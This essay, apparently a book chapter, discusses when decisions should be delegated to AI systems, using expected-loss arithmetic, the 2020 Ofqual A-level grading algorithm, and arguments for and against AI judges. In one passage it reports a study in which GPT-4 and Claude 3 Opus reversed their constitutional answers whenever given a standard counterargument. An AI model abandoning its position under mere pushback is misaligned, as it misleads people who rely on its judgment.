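Comparing expected losses doesn't in itself require 95% confidence. Someone who started out thinking every failure rate was equally plausible would estimate the rate at about 1/n after n clean cases, and would break even after 25,000. The stricter standard is safer, but if the system never fails severely, the hospital loses 0.04 units on every case that people decide while it waits. Over 75,000 cases that adds up to 3,000 units, as much as three severe failures, or 3,000 deaths if each ordinary error is a death.

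The break-even rate is sensitive to the details of the decision.

| Change to the example | Break-even rate | Failure-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 25,000 | 75,000 |
| People can undo 90% of the costly failures in time | 1 in 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Waiting for a person costs another 0.06 per case | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| There is a 10% chance that the objective omits something worth 0.3 per case | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

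Hospitals can make wrong discharges easier to reverse. If a nurse phones every discharged patient the next morning, a wrong discharge may lead to a second trip to hospital instead of a death. The call makes the system's mistakes less harmful, so the hospital needs to do less testing even though the system is no more accurate.

Sometimes waiting for a person is the worst option. The defibrillators in railway stations analyse a collapsed person's heart rhythm and determine whether a shock would help. The chance of survival falls by roughly 7% to 10% for every minute without treatment, so people would die if the device had to wait for a cardiologist's approval. Refusing to delegate can also cause deaths more slowly. A hospital that refuses to use an AI system is rarely blamed for them, because nobody can identify the patients the system would have saved.

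Unlike doubt about the failure rate, doubt about whether the system has the right objective doesn't shrink as it handles more cases without failure. If there is a 10% chance that the objective omits something worth 0.4 per case, the expected loss of 0.04 per case cancels the system's whole advantage, and no failure rate is low enough to justify handing the decision over. The people deciding now may also have the wrong objective, so the calculation should include only the difference between their expected loss from this and the system's.

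### Grades without exams

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. In England these included A levels, which students usually take at eighteen and which decide most university places. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had advised holding the exams with social distancing. It told Parliament that the education secretary instead directed it to standardise teachers' assessments and avoid excessive grade inflation (Ofqual, 2020).

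Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that teachers estimated a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Taken together, the estimates were implausibly generous, and would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Ofqual's model therefore predicted how many students at each school would have got each grade, using the school's past results in the subject and any difference in earlier attainment between its current and previous students. The teachers' rankings determined which students got which grades. For groups of fewer than 15 students, the model gave more weight to the teachers' estimates.

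Students received their results on 13 August. According to Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020), the model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades and raised 2.26%. Research Professional News reports that 35.6% went down by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more. Four days later, after a public outcry, the government and Ofqual abandoned the model. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that students then received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

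In Ofqual's own tests on data from 2019, the model's predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual considered this broadly comparable to the consistency of examiners' marking, but "within one grade" is a loose standard when a student can lose a university place by a single grade.

Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, described the underlying problem to MPs in the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). Suppose 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would do worse on the day and get a B. If nothing else distinguishes the students, a model designed to get as many grades right as possible should give all of them an A, and about 800 of those grades will be correct. A model that has to keep the usual number of As must give 200 students a B. Only about 680 of its grades will be correct,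 because it will be right about 80% of the As and 20% of the Bs. The failure therefore came partly from the second premise. The stated objective included a stable national distribution, which protects the value of grades from year to year, but meeting it meant giving some students a grade they probably would not have got.

An exam would have disappointed about 200 students too, but each would have had a chance to earn the A. Ofqual concluded that no way of awarding grades will keep public confidence unless students can affect the result by showing what they know in a fair test, and that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable. Ofqual designed the algorithm, so this conclusion is convenient for it. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* gives the conclusion some support, because it found that all four UK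 nations' models lost public confidence despite their differences. But all four relied on schools' past results for at least some qualifications, so people might have accepted an algorithm that didn't.

### Reasons, appeals and someone to answer

A student who asked why she got a B might have learned that her teacher had ranked her ninth and that the model allowed her school eight As. That explains the grade, but it doesn't give her a reason to think she deserved it.

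She also had little chance to contest it. Ofqual knew that the model could grade able students too low at schools with weak past results. It estimated that this affected about 0.2% of young people's grades, but said it couldn't tell in advance which grades to change and relied on appeals to correct them. Students could not appeal just because they thought their teacher had underestimated them. They had to show something like bias or a plainly unreasonable grade, and they had no exam paper to point to. Before the results came out, Schools Week reported that the education committee had warned that the appeals system would favour the "well-heeled and sharp-elbowed".

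It was also unclear who was answerable. The education secretary had chosen the policy, Ofqual had designed the model, and teachers had supplied the rankings. On the Saturday after results day, Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, which it said it had agreed with the education secretary's office. He objected that evening, and Ofqual's board withdrew the rules after meeting at around ten o'clock. The Office for Statistics Regulation recommends making clear in advance who is accountable for commissioning a model and who for developing it.

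Involving people did not solve this. Mishcon de Reya's *Potential data protection challenges to A level results* explains that data protection law lets people ask for a new decision if a significant decision about them was made solely by automated means. But according to the data regulator, quoted in Computer Weekly, Ofqual said that no automated decision-making took place, because teachers and exam board officers were involved. If Ofqual was correct, their involvement took away a student's legal right to ask for a new decision, even though nobody had looked at her work and decided that it deserved a B.

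Being able to contest a decision matters partly because appeals find mistakes. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, identifies the lack of such protections as a root cause of harm from automated decisions. In the Netherlands, an automated system used in the 2010s to accuse people of welfare fraud led to a scandal that brought down the government. But Narayanan also describes objections that would remain even if the errors disappeared or affected everyone equally. For example, jailing a defendant for what he might do arguably fails to treat him as someone who can choose not to do it, however accurate the prediction.

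Being accurate also doesn't give an AI system the authority to settle a dispute about values. Somebody had to decide how far to protect the value of grades at the expense of students who might have done better. Taylor told MPs that this choice belonged to elected politicians. A more accurate model would only have carried out their choice better.

### The argument against AI judges

Ofqual's model made many mistakes, so the case doesn't show whether people could reasonably object to a system that made none. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi argues that courts shouldn't use an AI judge even if its decisions matched a good human judge's word for word.

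His thought experiment has two judges. A Martian, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, knows where every particle is and can calculate what any human judge would write. A "syntax monster" can do the same from the patterns of words in existing texts. If either one orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings and Tom asks why, the Martian can truthfully say only that the particles were arranged so that a human judge would have written this, and the monster only that the patterns of words pointed to it. Neither answer is even an attempt to show that Tom ought to pay. A human judge can at least try to justify the order by citing a rule, even if the rule is a bad one.

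Afrouzi thinks every AI system is in the monster's position, however advanced it becomes, because it works by correlation. This doesn't matter for a market forecast, which nobody expects to rest on a moral or legal reason, but he argues people rightly expect one from a court.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh holds that it is enough for an AI judge to write persuasive arguments for its decisions. Afrouzi replies that the machine would not have based its decisions on these arguments. This matters, he says, because many legal cases have no right answer until a court decides them. In such cases, the outcome is right partly because it came from a process people could defend beforehand, and deciding on the basis of reasons is part of that defence. This is his best point, because an accuracy score has nothing to measure if there is no right answer beforehand.

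Afrouzi's claim about correlation is less secure, because how a system learned doesn't determine what its decisions depend on. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, as we would expect from a judge who applied the rule. Afrouzi could answer that a machine predicting what such a judge would write would behave the same way. But then Tom could never tell from the decisions whether the machine was applying the rule or predicting a judge who does. In the lecture summarised by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner also doubts that a language model's stated reasons are the real basis for its decisions, but the same doubt often applies to human judges.

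Afrouzi answers that even if human reasoning is sometimes opaque, that doesn't justify replacing it with something that has no reasons at all. He finds juries harder to explain, since they give no reasons for their verdicts, and accepts that he may have to limit his argument to trials without a jury. He also sets the standard so low that mechanically following a rule or acting on a tyrant's whim would meet it. He means it only as a minimum, but it doesn't give Tom much protection, since a tyrant can meet it while a machine that makes no mistakes can't.

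The argument also allows more delegation than it first seems to. Afrouzi doesn't object to breathalysers, because the law decides what happens to a drunk driver and the device only takes a measurement. By the same reasoning, a legislature could require courts to release any defendant with less than a 10% risk of missing court, and have a model estimate the risk.

Somebody would still have to choose the 10%. As Markou also argued, automation moves such choices instead of removing them. Coan and Surden call this the "law of conservation of judgment" in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*. They gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the questions from two US Supreme Court cases, on abortion and affirmative action. The models' answers were consistent with each other but changed with the wording of the prompt, and both models reversed their answers every time they were given a standard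 counterargument. Newer models may hold their positions better, but whoever writes the question will still influence the answer.

### Human institutions that fall short

Defenders of AI systems can reply that human institutions often fail to provide reasons, appeals or accountability. In the bail study, judges departed from their usual practice mostly because of noise, and no defendant could contest a judge's mood. Courts are also slow, which hurts the poor most. Afrouzi blames this on underfunding, which is a political choice, and denies that we must choose between backlogs and AI judges. He is right that governments could fund courts better, but a tenant who waits two years for a hearing depends on the courts her government actually funds. Coan and Surden judge AI by comparison with human decision-makers, and see the most promise for language models in places like busy lower courts.

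A model is also easier to examine than a person. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) shows that, at the top grades, the gap between teachers' grades and final ones was larger for better-off students, while at lower grades it was larger for poorer students. Researchers can analyse teachers' grades this way too, but they can't change one fact and rerun a teacher's judgment, as they can with a model. Such a test helps a student only if she can get the result.

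The outcry in 2020 is also weak evidence that the teachers' grades were fairer, because students seldom complain about a grade that is too high. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that results based on the teachers' grades averaged about half a grade higher than in previous years, though without any substantial new bias. Those harmed included the next year's applicants, who had to compete with the 2020 students for the same opportunities. David Simmonds, an MP on the education committee, said he was getting more complaints about the consequences of the reversal than about the original A-level results.

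Better institutions can provide much of what was missing in 2020. A welfare office could let a system approve claims, have a named official decide every refusal, and give the claimant reasons and a right of appeal. This would protect claimants better than an overworked official whose refusals nobody reviews. Avoiding statistical models also harms people if the alternative is worse. The Office for Statistics Regulation worried that the grading failure would make public bodies avoid models altogether, and the next year the education secretary promised to trust teachers "rather than algorithms".

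### Which decisions to delegate

These considerations support delegating some decisions more fully than others. The last column of the table assumes that the system has passed suitable tests for the task.

| Decision | Clarity of the goal | When the outcome is known | Reversibility of errors | Dispute over values | Delegation supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a shock with a defibrillator | High | Within minutes | Low | Low | Full |
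| Blocking a card payment | High | Within days or weeks | High | Low | Full, with a quick way to unblock it |
| Admitting an older patient after a fall | Partial | Days to months later | Partial | Patients differ | Clear admissions only; advice on the rest |
| Jailing a defendant before trial | Set partly by law | Months later, and never for those jailed | Low | High | Low-risk releases under a legal rule; a judge decides on jail |
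| Grading students without exams | Low | Never | Partial, on appeal | High | Checks on teachers' grades |
| Interpreting a constitution | Low | Often never | Low | Very high | Research and drafting |

The need for a quick decision isn't enough to justify delegating it. An automated defibrillator must act within minutes, but it affects one person, who will probably die without help, and doctors can study thousands of earlier cases. A nuclear warning may also leave only minutes, but no test record could show that the risk of delegating the response is low enough.

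In the table, the system has more power to release defendants on bail than to jail them, because a released defendant has no reason to demand a hearing and a jailed one loses time that can't be returned. Releases can still harm other people, so a legislature should set the threshold. The same approach suits hospital admission. A system can admit patients whom every doctor would admit, but a physician should talk to the woman with the 4% risk before anyone decides whether to admit her.

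Consent can justify more delegation than the table suggests. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI system for settling disputes, and two companies can agree to use it because it is faster and cheaper than a human arbitrator. They accept its authority in advance and can go elsewhere next time. Consent doesn't justify using AI in the same way in criminal trials, because defendants can't choose their court. Posner says that for close calls he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". An AI judge might decide these cases just as fairly, but the defendant would have nobody to argue with about the decision.
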